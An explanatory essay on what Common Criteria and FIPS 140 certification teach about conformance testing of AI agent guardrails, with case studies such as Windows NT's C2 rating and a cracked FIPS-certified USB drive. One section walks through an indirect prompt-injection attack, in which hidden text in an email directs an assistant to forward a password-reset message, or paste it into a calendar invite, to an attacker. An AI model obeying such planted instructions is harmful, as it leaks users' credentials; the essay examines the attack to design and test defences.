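# Lessons from Common Criteria and FIPS certification for conformance testing of agent guardrails

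## What are Common Criteria, FIPS 140 and agent guardrails?

Common Criteria and FIPS 140 are the two main government-backed systems for certifying the security of computer products. Common Criteria covers IT products in general, from firewalls and operating systems to smartcards and printers. FIPS 140 covers only cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs encryption and holds the keys. Under both, a vendor takes its product to a commercial laboratory, which tests it against published requirements. A government body then reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate. Standards bodies and companies are now writing comparable tests for guardrails, a much newer kind of product that protects AI agents from hijacking and misuse. They face many of the same choices as the designers of the older schemes, and there is a long record of how those choices turned out.

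Certificates exist because most buyers cannot inspect what they buy. A certificate lets a bank or a ministry rely on someone who has examined the product. When customers can't measure quality, bad products drive out good ones, which economists call a market for lemons. *Assurance and Sustainability* (Anderson, 2020), a textbook chapter on security evaluation, says security has been such a market for generations.

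A US purchasing rule, quoted in NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023), requires agencies to buy certified commercial products where those products protect information on national security systems. NIAP, the National Information Assurance Partnership, runs Common Criteria certification in the United States. The rule also requires FIPS validation where applicable, so one product may need both.

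### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The United States and its allies drew up Common Criteria in the mid-1990s to replace their separate national schemes. They followed the European model, in which the vendor arranges and pays for the evaluation, rather than the American "Orange Book" model, in which government staff did the work at public expense.

A company that wants to sell a router to government agencies begins with a protection profile, a standard set of security requirements for one class of product, here network devices. Common Criteria (2022), in the first part of the current edition, defines a profile as an "implementation-independent statement of security needs", meaning that it applies to any network device, whatever the vendor's design. Officials, vendors, laboratory staff and academics write the profiles in working groups. A profile written by an international group is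 called a collaborative protection profile.

The company then writes a security target, which describes what this particular router does and which the laboratory will judge it against. In this document, the company also draws a boundary around the part of the product to be evaluated, called the target of evaluation. Everything outside the boundary belongs to the "operational environment", and the evaluators do not check whether it works correctly.

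An evaluation laboratory, an accredited company usually under contract to the vendor, then tests the product. Its staff unbox the router and follow the vendor's manuals to put it in its evaluated configuration, the exact version and settings to which the certificate will apply. They run the tests for each requirement. Patel, who evaluated network and server products at a NIAP-accredited laboratory, gives an example in *SoK* (2026). A security target lists twelve cipher suites (combinations of encryption methods for a secure connection), but when the evaluator offers them to the device one at a time, it accepts only nine. Testing of that requirement stops, and the vendor has to amend the security target. The evaluators also search public sources for known weaknesses that might affect the product and try to exploit the ones they find.

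The laboratory records its evidence in an evaluation technical report and sends it to the scheme, the national body that sets the rules and reviews the laboratories' work. If the reviewers are satisfied, the scheme issues a certificate and publishes the security target with a short certification report. The scheme does not publish the technical report. In Patel's account, the buyer gets a narrow assurance that an accredited laboratory examined this version, in this configuration, against the requirements in this security target, and that a national scheme reviewed the work.

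Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, member countries accept one another's certificates, so a vendor can have a product evaluated once and sell it in many countries. Common Criteria's *News and Events* counted 36 members in August 2025, and the portal's Common Criteria list shows that 18 issue certificates and 18 only accept them. Britain stopped issuing certificates and became an accepting member in 2019, when its National Cyber Security Centre concluded that running a national scheme was no longer a good use of its resources. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from BSI's German scheme, recognition covers evaluations against collaborative profiles and otherwise only those at the lower grades of scrutiny, up to EAL2.

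### Assurance levels and exact conformance

An evaluation assurance level, or EAL, is Common Criteria's grade, from 1 to 7, for how rigorously the laboratory examined a product. It is easy to misread as a grade for how secure the product is. A higher level means that evaluators saw more of the design and assumed a more capable attacker. The fifth part of Common Criteria (2022) sets out the levels, of which these are the first five:

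| Level | Official name | What evaluators have in front of them | Attacker they assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The product, its manuals and a limited security target | No set strength; they search for publicly known weaknesses |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Also a basic design description and the vendor's test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Also fuller test coverage and evidence about the development environment | Basic |
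| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Also the source code or hardware drawings | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Also a semi-formal, modular design | Moderate |

A "basic" attacker has limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. EAL7, the highest level, requires a formally verified design, which means a mathematical proof about the design. Anderson gives EAL4 as the highest level that commercial products commonly reach, and counted 85 products at EAL6 or above among 1,472 certified in 2020.

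The United States has stopped using evaluation assurance levels (EALs). Arnold and Compton (2013), in *Exact Conformance*, told that year's Common Criteria conference that the US scheme would no longer accept products with security targets that vendors had devised themselves. Under the rule now in force, called exact conformance, a product's security target must match an approved protection profile and add nothing to it, so every product in the class faces the same requirements. The 2022 edition of the international standard added exact conformance. EALs remain in use elsewhere, and in April ISO (2026) published a new edition of the part of the standard that defines them.

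Buyers can compare products more easily because two certified firewalls have passed the same tests, which was never true of two firewalls at EAL4 with different security targets. NIAP also promises vendors more predictable, faster and cheaper evaluations. The drawback is that whoever writes the profile decides what the laboratory examines in every evaluation. "One profile per product class" is a slight simplification, since many products do several jobs. NIAP tightened its rule on this in February 2025. *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, by the testing laboratory atsec, explains that a vendor must now claim every applicable profile and add-on module that corresponds to the main purpose for which it markets the product. By March 2025, the programme included more than 250 products and 1,000 product configurations, according to *US NIAP Overview* by NIAP's director, Rolf (2025).

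### How a FIPS 140 validation works

FIPS stands for Federal Information Processing Standard. FIPS 140 has a narrow enough scope that much of the testing can be exact. Validation has two layers, one for the algorithms and one for the module that contains them.

The Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP) tests the algorithms. NIST, the US standards agency, founded it with its Canadian counterpart in July 1995. According to *CAVP Testing*, by the testing laboratory ECSEC, the laboratory supplies input values, the vendor's implementation processes them, and the algorithm passes if the results are correct. The simplest form is a known-answer test. A standard encryption algorithm such as AES has exactly one correct output for a given key and block of data, so the tester needs no judgement to mark the result. ECSEC says testing usually takes about a month. A vendor must pass this stage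 before its module can be validated, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program*.

The module test is broader and covers the whole unit, including how it stores and erases keys, who may operate it, what it does when a self-test fails, and how well it withstands physical tampering. The vendor contracts with an accredited laboratory and hands over the module and its documents. The laboratory then works through a fixed catalogue called the Derived Test Requirements. NIST notes on its public list of modules under test that the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), the US-Canadian programme that issues the certificate, has no detailed information about a module until the laboratory submits its report.

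NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the next steps. The laboratory submits its test report and a signed letter recommending validation. NIST collects a fee in some cases, and CMVP staff make a quick first check. The module then waits until reviewers are free, which can delay a product for a long time. The reviewers read the submission and send comments to the laboratory, which answers them and retests if necessary. After a final joint review, the CMVP assigns a certificate number and adds the module to its public list. The government reviews only documents and leaves handling the module to the laboratory.

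Validated modules carry one of four security levels. Level 1 requires no special physical protection, level 2 requires that tampering leave signs, level 3 requires active resistance to tampering, and level 4 requires protection against an attacker with full physical access. Anderson judges that a vendor can reach level 3 fairly easily by potting the circuit in epoxy resin, but that level 4 is so hard that only a few devices have ever reached it.

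The current version is FIPS 140-3, which follows the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. According to the consultancy Encryption Consulting, the main changes from its predecessor, FIPS 140-2, are updated requirements for software and firmware and, at the higher levels, tests against "non-invasive" attacks, which extract secrets without opening the device, for example by measuring its power consumption. The CMVP stopped accepting new modules under FIPS 140-2 in September 2021, but certificates already issued stayed valid. An archived NIST timetable gives 21 September 2026 as the last day for using 140-2 modules in new systems, after which their certificates move to a historical list.

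### Agents, prompt injection and guardrails

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and acts through tools such as email, files, browsers or code. For example, a user might ask an email assistant to "go through this morning's messages and answer anything urgent." The assistant's software passes the request to a language model, along with a list of tools for searching the mailbox, opening messages and sending them. The model responds with a tool call, such as a request to open the newest message. The software carries out the call and returns the message's text to the model, which chooses the next step. This repeats until the job is done.

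Suppose one of the messages comes from a stranger and looks like a question about an invoice. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, the sender has added an instruction to find the latest password-reset email and forward it to an outside address. The user does not see this line, but the model processes it because it receives the message as plain text. That text arrives in the same stream as the user's request, and the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from content. If it follows the instruction, the attacker gets a working reset link without touching the user's computer. This is prompt injection, the manipulation of an agent through instructions placed in text it processes. The injection is indirect when, as here, the instructions are in content the agent retrieves.

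A guardrail is a control outside the model that inspects, limits or blocks what the agent reads, says or does. The email assistant has four places where a guardrail can go.

A guardrail on the input examines the user's request, which is innocent here, so it would miss the attack. A guardrail on retrieved content examines each email before it reaches the model and can remove the hidden line if it recognises the line as an instruction. A guardrail on tool calls can step in when the assistant is about to send a password-reset email to an address that the user has never written to. It can block the action or ask the user to confirm it, however the stranger's message is worded. A guardrail on the output examines the text that the assistant presents to the user. It might catch a leaked password in a summary, but the forwarded email would already have been sent.

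Anyone who tests such a guardrail has to separate its effect from the model's. The model may decline the hidden instruction by itself (a model refusal), and a tester who checks only whether the email was sent would wrongly credit the guardrail. The tester also has to count false positives, which are legitimate requests that the guardrail blocks, such as one from the user's IT department to forward a message. A guardrail that blocked all email would stop every attack of this kind, but it would be too restrictive for anyone to use.

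### Conformance testing and adversarial testing

A conformance test checks whether a product meets a written requirement. For the email assistant, the requirement might be that the guardrail blocks any message to a new recipient until the user confirms it. The tester prepares a set of emails with hidden instructions, runs the assistant on each one and records what happens. A conformance suite is a fixed, usually published, collection of such tests. It is valuable because a second laboratory can run the same cases and compare results, and a vendor knows in advance what it has to do.

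In adversarial testing, the tester starts from the attacker's goal, getting the reset email out of the mailbox, and may use any method to achieve it. The tester might rephrase the instruction, translate it, split it across two messages, or have the email forwarded to a colleague whose account the attacker already controls. The testing is adaptive when the tester changes the attack in response to the defence. A pass is harder to interpret here because it depends on how skilled the tester was and how long they tried.

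Even at EAL1, Common Criteria lists conformance testing and the search for vulnerabilities as separate items. Patel points out that the standard can prescribe functional tests step by step, but can prescribe vulnerability analysis only as a process of searching, forming hypotheses and trying them, so the depth of the analysis depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. The algorithm tests of FIPS 140 are entirely conformance tests.

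Work on carrying the older framework over to AI has begun. A March 2026 statement from CCUF (2026), the Common Criteria users' forum, lists an ISO project to extend the standard to AI functions and another on grading the strength of attacks against deep learning. Whoever writes such tests, for Common Criteria or outside it, will have to reckon with four failures that recur in the older schemes:

- Checkbox compliance: the vendor and the laboratory satisfy the wording of each requirement, whether or not the product protects its users.
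- Products built for the test: the vendor designs or tunes the product to pass tests it knows in advance, and the product does worse against attacks outside them.
- Evaluators whom the vendor chooses and pays: the laboratory has a commercial reason to go easy on its customer.
- Certificates that lag behind products: the certificate applies to one fixed version, while the vendor goes on changing the product and attackers go on finding new methods.

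## What does a certificate cover, and how does certification become a checkbox?

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product, in one configuration, against one security target, and these limits are easy to forget. For example, a hospital might buy a certified firewall. The laboratory tested version 7.2, but the hospital installs 7.4 because the vendor now ships that version. The evaluated configuration had remote management switched off, and the hospital's administrators switch it on because they look after six sites. The security target covered traffic filtering and administrator logins, but the hospital chose this model for its malware scanner, which the vendor had left out of the evaluation. The certificate is accurate, but it covers very little of what the hospital does with the firewall.

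The hospital's purchasing officer checked that the product was on the government's list. Nobody lied to the hospital, but the list gives only a yes or a no. Patel treats this as a problem of compression. By the end of an evaluation, the laboratory knows which requirements it tested thoroughly, which it could barely test, and which settings its results depend on, but the certificate shows only that the product passed. This leads to checkbox compliance, because a vendor whose customers look only at whether a product is certified gains nothing by doing more than the minimum to pass.

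### Nine ways an evaluation goes wrong

Patel looked at the daily work of Common Criteria evaluators and sorted its recurring failures into nine classes, roughly in the order they arise. Earlier critics had mostly asked who pays for evaluations or counted the vulnerabilities in certified products.

| Class | What goes wrong | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| E1 Scoping | The boundary is too wide, too narrow, or hollow because the environment handles key functions | Marketing staff or consultants set the scope before anyone checks what evidence exists |
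| E2 Profile conformance | The product lacks something the protection profile requires | The vendor chose the profile for market access without comparing it with the product |
| E3 Requirement coverage | The product behaves differently from its security target | The vendor copied old claims or worked from specification sheets |
| E4 Evidence | Documents and test records do not support the verdict | Vendor and laboratory treat evidence as a by-product |
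| E5 Cryptography | Algorithm certificates do not match the product, or nobody can document its source of randomness | The vendor bought in the chip and the software library |
| E6 Test coverage | Tests reach less of the product than the certificate implies | Some behaviour is hard to trigger, and testers try requirements one at a time |
| E7 Vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a limited search for a determined attack | The search has limits that real attackers ignore |
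| E8 Guidance | The manuals do not lead to the evaluated configuration, or nobody reads them | The writers never tried the manual on a new device |
| E9 Drift | The product and its settings change after certification | The certificate describes a single moment |

The taxonomy is qualitative and based on one evaluator's experience at one US laboratory between 2019 and 2021. Patel makes no claim about how often each failure occurs. The paper leaves out the laboratory's own cases because of client confidentiality, so every named example comes from public records. Those records are enough to establish classes E1, E2, E5, E7 and E9 on their own. For the other four, they mainly corroborate what Patel saw in the laboratory.

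Some of these failures hurt the vendor more than the buyer. When a product lacks a required feature or contradicts its own security target, testing stops and the vendor pays for the delay. But a product can pass even when its scoping, guidance and vulnerability analysis are all poor, and the buyer then bears the consequences.

### Boundaries, manuals and the search for weaknesses

A vendor that draws its boundary too wide creates problems for itself. For example, if it includes another company's software library, it may be unable to supply the design documents the laboratory needs. If it draws the boundary too narrow, the evaluation runs smoothly, but the certificate leaves out parts that customers rely on.

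A vendor can narrow a claim less visibly by assigning functions to the operational environment. If the vendor declares in its security target that a company directory will check users' passwords, password checking becomes an assumption that the evaluators have no reason to test. Patel accepts that each such delegation may be reasonable, but enough of them leave little to evaluate.

*Assurance and Sustainability* describes how vendors had smartcards certified as secure devices for creating electronic signatures in Europe. A smartcard has no trustworthy screen, so it signs whatever the computer sends it, including a document that a virus has substituted. That problem was too hard to solve, and the evaluations excluded it. Anderson also describes vendors who submit a device's startup code for evaluation but leave out most of its operating system.

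Schemes sometimes object when a vendor draws the evaluation boundary too narrowly. Patel found a security target from the Canadian scheme whose revision history records that the vendor widened the boundary in response to the certifier's observations.

The vendor's manuals matter because following them is the only way to put a new device into its evaluated configuration. Evaluators are the first outsiders to try, and Patel describes missing steps, menus that the vendor had since renamed, and mistakes that ended in a factory reset. Evaluators can at least consult the security target and the test plan, which a hospital administrator doesn't have. Some manuals also don't explain how to save a setting permanently, so the device leaves its evaluated configuration the first time it restarts.

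Administrators may not read even a correct manual. Vendors usually put the instructions for the evaluated configuration in a separate Common Criteria supplement, because that configuration restricts what the product can do. Administrators work from the ordinary manual and can run a certified product for years without knowing that the supplement exists. Patel, an experienced evaluator, believes that where the two manuals differ, almost nobody runs the configuration that the laboratory tested, but no customer survey supports this judgement.

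In evaluations against a protection profile, "vulnerability analysis" only requires evaluators to look up known weaknesses and try them out, with the "basic" attacker described earlier in mind. Products that seek certification tend to attract stronger attackers than that. Buyers probably read more into this term than any other, and may picture skilled attackers working on the product for weeks.

The search also depends on the vendor naming the product's components. If a router contains an outdated encryption library that the vendor hasn't listed, the evaluators don't know to look up that library's flaws. When the vendor lists components honestly, the search reliably catches old, easy-to-exploit weaknesses. Patel notes that this class is the furthest from the paper's laboratory work, so the paper's account of it relies on the standard and published cases.

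### Windows NT and the disabled floppy drives

A well-known American case from before Common Criteria shows how a certificate's scope can get lost. On 31 July 1995 the National Security Agency (NSA) gave Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 a C2 rating under the Orange Book, the older American scheme. C2 required an operating system to keep users out of files they had no right to open, and to record their attempts in a log they could not erase. Schneier (2001) pointed out in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* that the rating applied only to a machine with no network connection and no removable media.

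The trade press reported both exclusions. In Route Fifty's *NT critic gets audience with DOD chieftains* (1998), Microsoft officials said the NSA had evaluated NT 3.5 as a standalone system, without networking. The NSA's list named only three computer models on which the rating held. According to Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995), the evaluators tested the two Compaq models on that list with their floppy drives disabled.

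The floppy drive mattered because anyone could use it to bypass Windows. At a Washington conference that spring, the security consultant Robert Wainright started an NT computer from a floppy disk, then read, copied and deleted protected files without leaving a trace. NT was not running, so its access controls and log had no effect. I-NET, a contractor that reviewed NT for the Defense Information Systems Agency, concluded in June that this weakness left NT unable to provide the security features C2 required.

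The NSA replied that a system could earn a C2 rating only if it and its hardware prevented unauthorised starts from a floppy disk. The computers in the evaluation did this, but the head of Microsoft's certification team said that administrators of other computers would have to restrict access to the power switch, the floppy drive and the case. Security experts told Route Fifty that users rarely followed such cumbersome rules.

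The Defense Information Systems Agency had paid for I-NET's study, but it planned to install NT on every system connected to its 6,500-node network. Its chief information officer, Sarah Jane League, had approved the installations and was not aware of the study's conclusions. "We look to NSA for authority on these matters," League said, and added that the NSA had just certified NT. The NSA's rating was for standalone computers, but the agency was relying on it to equip a network.

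The C2 rating covered only one version of Windows NT, and that limit also got lost. By 1998 the Navy had made NT 4.0 its standard operating system, although the NSA had rated only 3.5. Microsoft's website told customers that NT Server "has been certified at the C2 level", in an answer that began by discussing version 4.0. The company's spokesman admitted that the passage was badly worded, according to Route Fifty's *Former Microsoft contractor Ed Curry says that the company deliberately misled government buyers* (1998), and Microsoft removed the claim. Curry, who had worked on the NT 3.5 rating, thought the ambiguity was deliberate, but Microsoft denied it. Version 4.0 earned its own C2 rating in December 1999, and this time the evaluation included networked machines, according to Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999).

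The NSA's careful Orange Book evaluation of Windows NT gave an accurate result for a narrow configuration, but buyers applied the rating to computers it had never covered. Commercial laboratories eager to please a customer cannot explain this, because the NSA ran the evaluations itself.

### The USB drive that opened without its password

SanDisk's Cruzer Enterprise FIPS Edition was a USB drive that encrypted everything stored on it. It held a FIPS 140-2 Level 2 certificate, and on 28 September 2009 it received a Common Criteria EAL2 certificate from the Australasian scheme. Within about three months, the German security company SySS had found a way to read the drive's contents without the password. SySS announced this in *Kryptografisch sicher?* ("Cryptographically secure?").

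When the owner plugged the drive in, a program stored on it ran on the computer and asked for the password. Schneier's *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* reproduces an explanation of the flaw. After a successful login, the program sent the same string of characters to every drive of this type, whatever the password was. SySS wrote a small tool that altered the program in the computer's memory so that it sent the string every time, which unlocked the drive. SySS did not need to break the encryption, which was sound.

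Similar drives from Kingston and Verbatim had the same flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* reports that Kingston recalled its affected models, while Verbatim and SanDisk issued software updates. SanDisk stressed in a bulletin, passed on in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2010/VULN011* (2010), that the problem was only in the application on the computer, not in the drive's hardware or firmware.

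NIST's first analysis, quoted in Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010), was likewise that the fault lay in the software authorising decryption "rather than the cryptographic module certified by NIST". NIST said it was investigating whether to change the certification process, but it had not revoked the drives' certificates when the article appeared.

These statements are consistent with the certification boundaries. *SanDisk Cruzer Enterprise FIPS edition Security Target* (Leiwo and Hendrie, 2009) excludes the password program from the target of evaluation. But a person who buys an encrypted drive wants to keep a thief from reading it, whether the thief exploits a flaw inside the boundary or outside it.

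The boundary explains only part of the failure. The same security target says that the drive itself compares the password with a stored copy before it releases any files. It also lists threats the drive must resist, including hostile software on the computer that fakes a login, although it describes that software as guessing passwords. MITRE's *CVE-2010-0224* (2010), the official vulnerability record, says instead that the program on the computer validated the password. If the record is correct, a central claim about the certified part of the product was wrong.

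The Australasian Information Security Evaluation Program's *Certification Report* (2009) suggests why the evaluation missed the flaw. No public development kit existed for the drive, so the evaluators used one for an older device, and they "were unable to exercise login and logout related functions via the API", the interface through which programs send commands to the drive. They may have tested the password window in the ordinary way, and the drive would have passed because it opened only with the correct password. Finding the flaw required sending the drive a command that the official program would not have sent. The scheme still listed authentication and password security among the functions it had evaluated.

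### Why the certificate becomes the goal

Purchasing rules require only the certificate, so two vendors can get onto the same approved list after having very different shares of their products evaluated. One might put its whole product inside the boundary, spend more on evidence and wait longer for the result, while the other submits a small core and starts selling sooner. Unless buyers compare the two security targets, the second vendor has the commercial advantage. Anderson observes that such measures become a matter of compliance over time, and that firms try to comply as cheaply as they can.

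The certificate also protects the buyer from blame. Anderson argues that third-party evaluation was supposed to make risks clearer but ended up as a "liability shield", particularly in government and in regulated industries such as banking. If a certified product fails, the official who bought it can say that the experts approved it, but an official who bought a safer product without a certificate has no such defence. League's answer about NT came close to using this defence.

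A security rating can influence purchasing even when it isn't required. Route Fifty reports that defence policy in the 1990s encouraged the use of rated products but did not require them. Even so, a market analyst quoted in an article that Aleph One circulated called the C2 rating a big factor in the Defense Department's adoption of NT. The analyst also credited the system's growing robustness.

Vendors use this value to market their products. While the Cruzer was still in testing, a SanDisk product manager told techpartner.news that certification would assure customers that the drive met rigorous security requirements (*SanDisk eligible for Common Criteria certification*). The reported remarks did not mention which parts of the drive the laboratory would examine.

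### Can buyers read the small print, and can vendors fix the problem?

Defenders of certification can fairly reply that the limits were public all along. Microsoft's *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT*, written for customers, states that "no operating system is ever C2 certified", because certification applies to a particular installation, including its hardware and surroundings. It also says that Microsoft left some components out of the evaluation to save time. The Australasian scheme advised buyers to read the security target and the scheme's own report before deciding whether to buy the SanDisk drive.

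This reply works well for Windows NT, because anyone who read the documents would have learned that the rating did not apply to a networked PC with a floppy drive. It works less well for the USB drive. A buyer who read the 53-page security target would have learned that the password program was outside the boundary, but would also have been reassured, apparently wrongly, that the drive checked the password itself. The only warning was the remark about login functions, in a paragraph on scope in the certification report. It takes a specialist to see why that remark matters, and certificates exist largely for buyers who don't have one.

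Exact conformance, the US rule described earlier, would now rule out a security target like SanDisk's, which claimed no protection profile. But a profile can itself be too narrow. Anderson complains that the firms behind a profile write it to cover what they can do easily.

Patel is more optimistic about vendors. Seven of the nine classes, all except vulnerability analysis and drift, result from decisions the vendor controls, and most of the remedies are cheap. The laboratory's test procedures are public, so a vendor can run them before the laboratory does. One engineer can compare a product with its protection profile, line by line, in about a week. Someone who did not write the manual can use it to set up a new device in the evaluated configuration and note every point where the instructions fail.

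Patel's preferred remedy is a command that shows an administrator whether the device is currently in its evaluated configuration. It would have shown the hospital that the certificate no longer covered its firewall after it turned on remote management. Cryptographic modules have had a similar indicator for years.

The count of seven out of nine is high partly because Patel included a failure in the taxonomy only if a product team could have prevented it before the evaluation. The remedies also work best where failure hurts the vendor. For scoping, Patel advises vendors to name who will supply evidence for each component, and to get a commitment or move the boundary if nobody can. That avoids a stalled evaluation, but it can also narrow the certificate. It gives a vendor no reason to include a component that customers depend on but that would be expensive to test.

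### What scope would mean for a guardrail

Certifying a guardrail apart from its surroundings means even less than certifying a USB drive that way. Suppose a laboratory tests a guardrail on the email assistant described earlier and certifies that it stops hidden instructions in messages. A buyer would need to know at least which agent the laboratory used, which model ran it, and which tools and permissions the agent had.

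If the customer switches to a cheaper model, the guardrail may have to stop attacks that the laboratory's model refused by itself, and the laboratory may never have seen whether the guardrail can stop them. A new tool can also open a route that the guardrail does not monitor. If a customer adds a calendar tool to the email assistant, an attacker's hidden instruction can tell the assistant to paste the password-reset link into a meeting invitation. A guardrail that inspects only outgoing email would let the invitation through.

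Permissions are the easiest part to change. In the test, the assistant might have had access to one person's mailbox and needed the user's approval before writing to a new address. Six months later, it has access to the finance department's shared mailbox, and an administrator has turned off the approvals because staff found them annoying. The product name and version still match the certificate, but an attacker can now reach far more and faces fewer safeguards.

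Vendors could also leave the difficult part to the environment, as Microsoft left the floppy drive to administrators. A guardrail's security target might include the assumption that users read each approval request carefully. The product could then pass its evaluation even if most users click "yes" without reading the request.

Trained components add a difficulty that firewalls mostly lack. A tester can check a firewall's encryption methods one by one, but Patel points out that a machine-learning component's behaviour can't be listed this way, and that its version changes whenever its weights (the numbers it learned in training) change. It is not yet clear what a requirement for a classifier should specify. If the guardrail is a trained classifier, a certificate would have to identify both the guardrail's model and the agent's, and a change to either would take the customer outside the evaluated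 configuration.

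## What can a fixed test suite show about a cryptographic module, and about a guardrail?

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and the standard that defines the function fixes every bit of the result. Every correct implementation of SHA-256 hashes the three letters "abc" to a value that begins with ba7816bf and ends with f20015ad. A laboratory can therefore give "abc" to a new cryptographic module, compare the 64 hexadecimal digits it returns with the known hash, and mark the answer right or wrong.

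By comparing one hash, this known-answer test checks all the arithmetic that its single input passes through. SHA-256 mixes the message in 64 rounds, each working on the output of the one before. If a programmer mistypes one constant in round 12, about half the bits of the final hash come out wrong. A faulty calculation has practically no chance of producing the right 256 bits by luck.

NIST tests hash functions in two main ways. Functional tests send single messages of many lengths, because programmers often make mistakes when a message exactly fills a block or runs slightly into the next. The Monte Carlo test starts from a random seed and has the module repeatedly hash its own outputs, reporting a result every 1,000 steps until there are 100. An error at any step makes all later results wrong. The Monte Carlo design dates to 1977, when NIST's predecessor used it for the DES cipher, partly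 so that nobody could build a device that only returned the published answers.

Encryption often needs random numbers, but a fixed test can still check the output if the tester can set those numbers. ML-KEM, a NIST standard for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers, allows this because its internal algorithms take the random values as inputs. *A Reproducibility Protocol for Cross-Implementation Evaluation of Post-Quantum ACVP Test Vectors* (2026) explains that a tester can supply fixed values and compare the resulting keys and ciphertext byte by byte.

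Known-answer tests work this well because the specification is exact and the same input always gives the same output, but they have still missed serious faults.

### Four gigabytes, and one byte more

A known-answer test checks only the code that its inputs reach. In *Extending NIST's CAVP Testing of Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations*, Mouha and Celi (2020) reported a fault in CoreCrypto, which provides encryption on iPhones and Macs. Given a message of about 4 gigabytes or more, 11 of the library's 12 hash functions went into an endless loop. Every version that then held a FIPS 140-2 validation had the fault. NIST's longest test message was 65,535 bits, about 8 kilobytes, which was too short to trigger the loop.

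The cause was one line of code that wiped the upper half of a 64-bit number, the count of bytes the library had processed. The library subtracted this count from the length of the message. Short messages were unaffected, but with a long one the remaining length never reached zero. An attacker could use the fault to freeze a program that checks signatures, even without a valid signature, because the program has to hash the message before it can reject it.

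NIST responded with a Large Data Test, which gives the module a short pattern to repeat until the message is gigabytes long. The test later exposed bugs in the encryption program GnuPG and in NSS, Mozilla's cryptographic library (Mouha, 2024, *How the SHA-3 Buffer Overflow Was Found using KLEE*).

It would not have caught a worse fault, which Mouha disclosed in October 2022. The fault was in the SHA-3 designers' own code for the algorithm, which NIST published as a hash standard in 2015. A program can hash a long message in pieces, for example as a download arrives. The code kept leftover bytes from one piece in a buffer and checked for free space by adding their number to the length of the next piece. If the first piece was 1 byte long and the next was 4,294,967,295 bytes, the sum was exactly 2^32, which a 32-bit counter stores as zero. The check passed, and the program wrote the second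 piece far past the end of the buffer.

An attacker could use this fault to run their own code on the victim's computer, and the US vulnerability database rated it 9.8 out of 10. The faulty code dated from January 2011, and the programming languages Python and PHP had both copied it. NIST's tests could not find the fault because they passed each message to the hash function in one piece. Even the Large Data Test, which used a bigger message, passed it in one piece.

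Mouha, Raunak and colleagues (2018) ran four new tests on the reference implementations from the competition that produced SHA-3. The tests were based on properties that any hash function should have, such as every bit of the message affecting the result. According to Mouha's slides, they found failures in 24 of the 51 first-round candidates and 2 of the 5 finalists. They found nothing wrong with Keccak, the winner, although its final-round code already contained the overflow.

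Another method, symbolic execution, finds the overflow in about a second. The tool KLEE works out what a program would do for every possible value of a variable instead of trying one value at a time. Mouha had it compare the program's internal counters after processing input in one long piece with the counters after processing the same length in two pieces. The counters should always match, and KLEE searches for lengths at which they don't. On corrected Keccak code, it took 39 seconds to prove that no such lengths exist, though with a simplified block size. The tester only has to specify a relation that must hold between two runs, and doesn't need a list of right answers.

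### Wycheproof and deliberately bad inputs

NIST's algorithm tests mostly check that a module handles valid inputs correctly, but attackers can send invalid ones. Google's cryptographers therefore went through the published attacks on cryptographic software and turned most of them into test cases. Bleichenbacher and Duong (2016) announced more than 80 of these cases in *Project Wycheproof*, and the cases had already uncovered over 40 security bugs. Some of the bugs let the testers recover private keys from widely used software.

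A cryptographic library can pass its tests and still be vulnerable to an invalid-curve attack. Two computers that use elliptic-curve cryptography to agree on a key send each other points on an agreed curve. An attacker instead sends a point on a different, weaker curve. If the library doesn't check that the point is on the agreed curve, it combines the point with its private key, and the result reveals a small part of that key. After sending enough of these points, the attacker has the whole key. Tests that use only valid points would not detect the missing check, because the library's arithmetic is correct.

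A more recent case is elliptic, a JavaScript library downloaded more than 10 million times a week. Trail of Bits' *We found cryptography bugs in the elliptic library using Wycheproof* (2025) describes how an intern at the security company ran the suite against it and found five vulnerabilities, three of them minor. In one of the serious ones, elliptic never checked that a number in the signature was smaller than a fixed limit, although the standard requires this check. Anyone with a valid signature could turn it into a second one that the library also accepted for the same message.

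The other serious fault made elliptic reject valid signatures when the hash of the message began with four zero bytes. About one message in four billion has such a hash. A tester who tried a million random messages would have had about one chance in 4,300 of seeing the fault. Wycheproof includes a message chosen because its hash starts that way, so the suite found the fault at once. Trail of Bits reported it to the library's maintainers in July 2024, and they had not fixed it when the company published its account in November 2025.

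C2SP, the community project that now maintains Wycheproof, advises developers to run the test cases after every change to their code. Bleichenbacher and Duong cautioned that a pass shows only that a library resists the attacks the suite tries to detect.

Wycheproof is still a suite of known-answer tests, and for many of its cases the known answer is "reject". We can be confident in that answer because a standard defines what a valid signature or a valid point is, and a short calculation shows whether a particular case meets the definition.

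### Combinations and refusals

Patel describes two further limits, both from the testing of whole products under Common Criteria. Evaluators test requirements one at a time, so the tests, Patel says, "form a list, not a matrix". For example, a server may correctly refuse a revoked certificate and correctly resume an interrupted connection, but no prescribed test checks whether it resumes a connection after the certificate has been revoked. The search for vulnerabilities is also too shallow to find this flaw.

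Nobody writes a test for every combination of settings because there are too many. A product with 12 on/off settings needs 12 tests if the evaluator switches each one on alone, 66 to test every pair, and 4,096 to test every combination. The SHA-3 overflow required both a leftover byte and a very long piece of input, so testing either condition alone would have missed it.

The other limit concerns refusals. Most security requirements describe something that must not happen, so an evaluator spends much of the day causing trouble and watching the product refuse it. Patel finds a correct refusal harder to test than a success at every step:

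- Staging it may be impossible from outside. A device should shut down when its source of randomness fails, but the evaluator may need a specially modified version of the device to make that happen.
- Judging it requires knowing the reason. A device that turns away a forged certificate because of some unrelated error has not passed.
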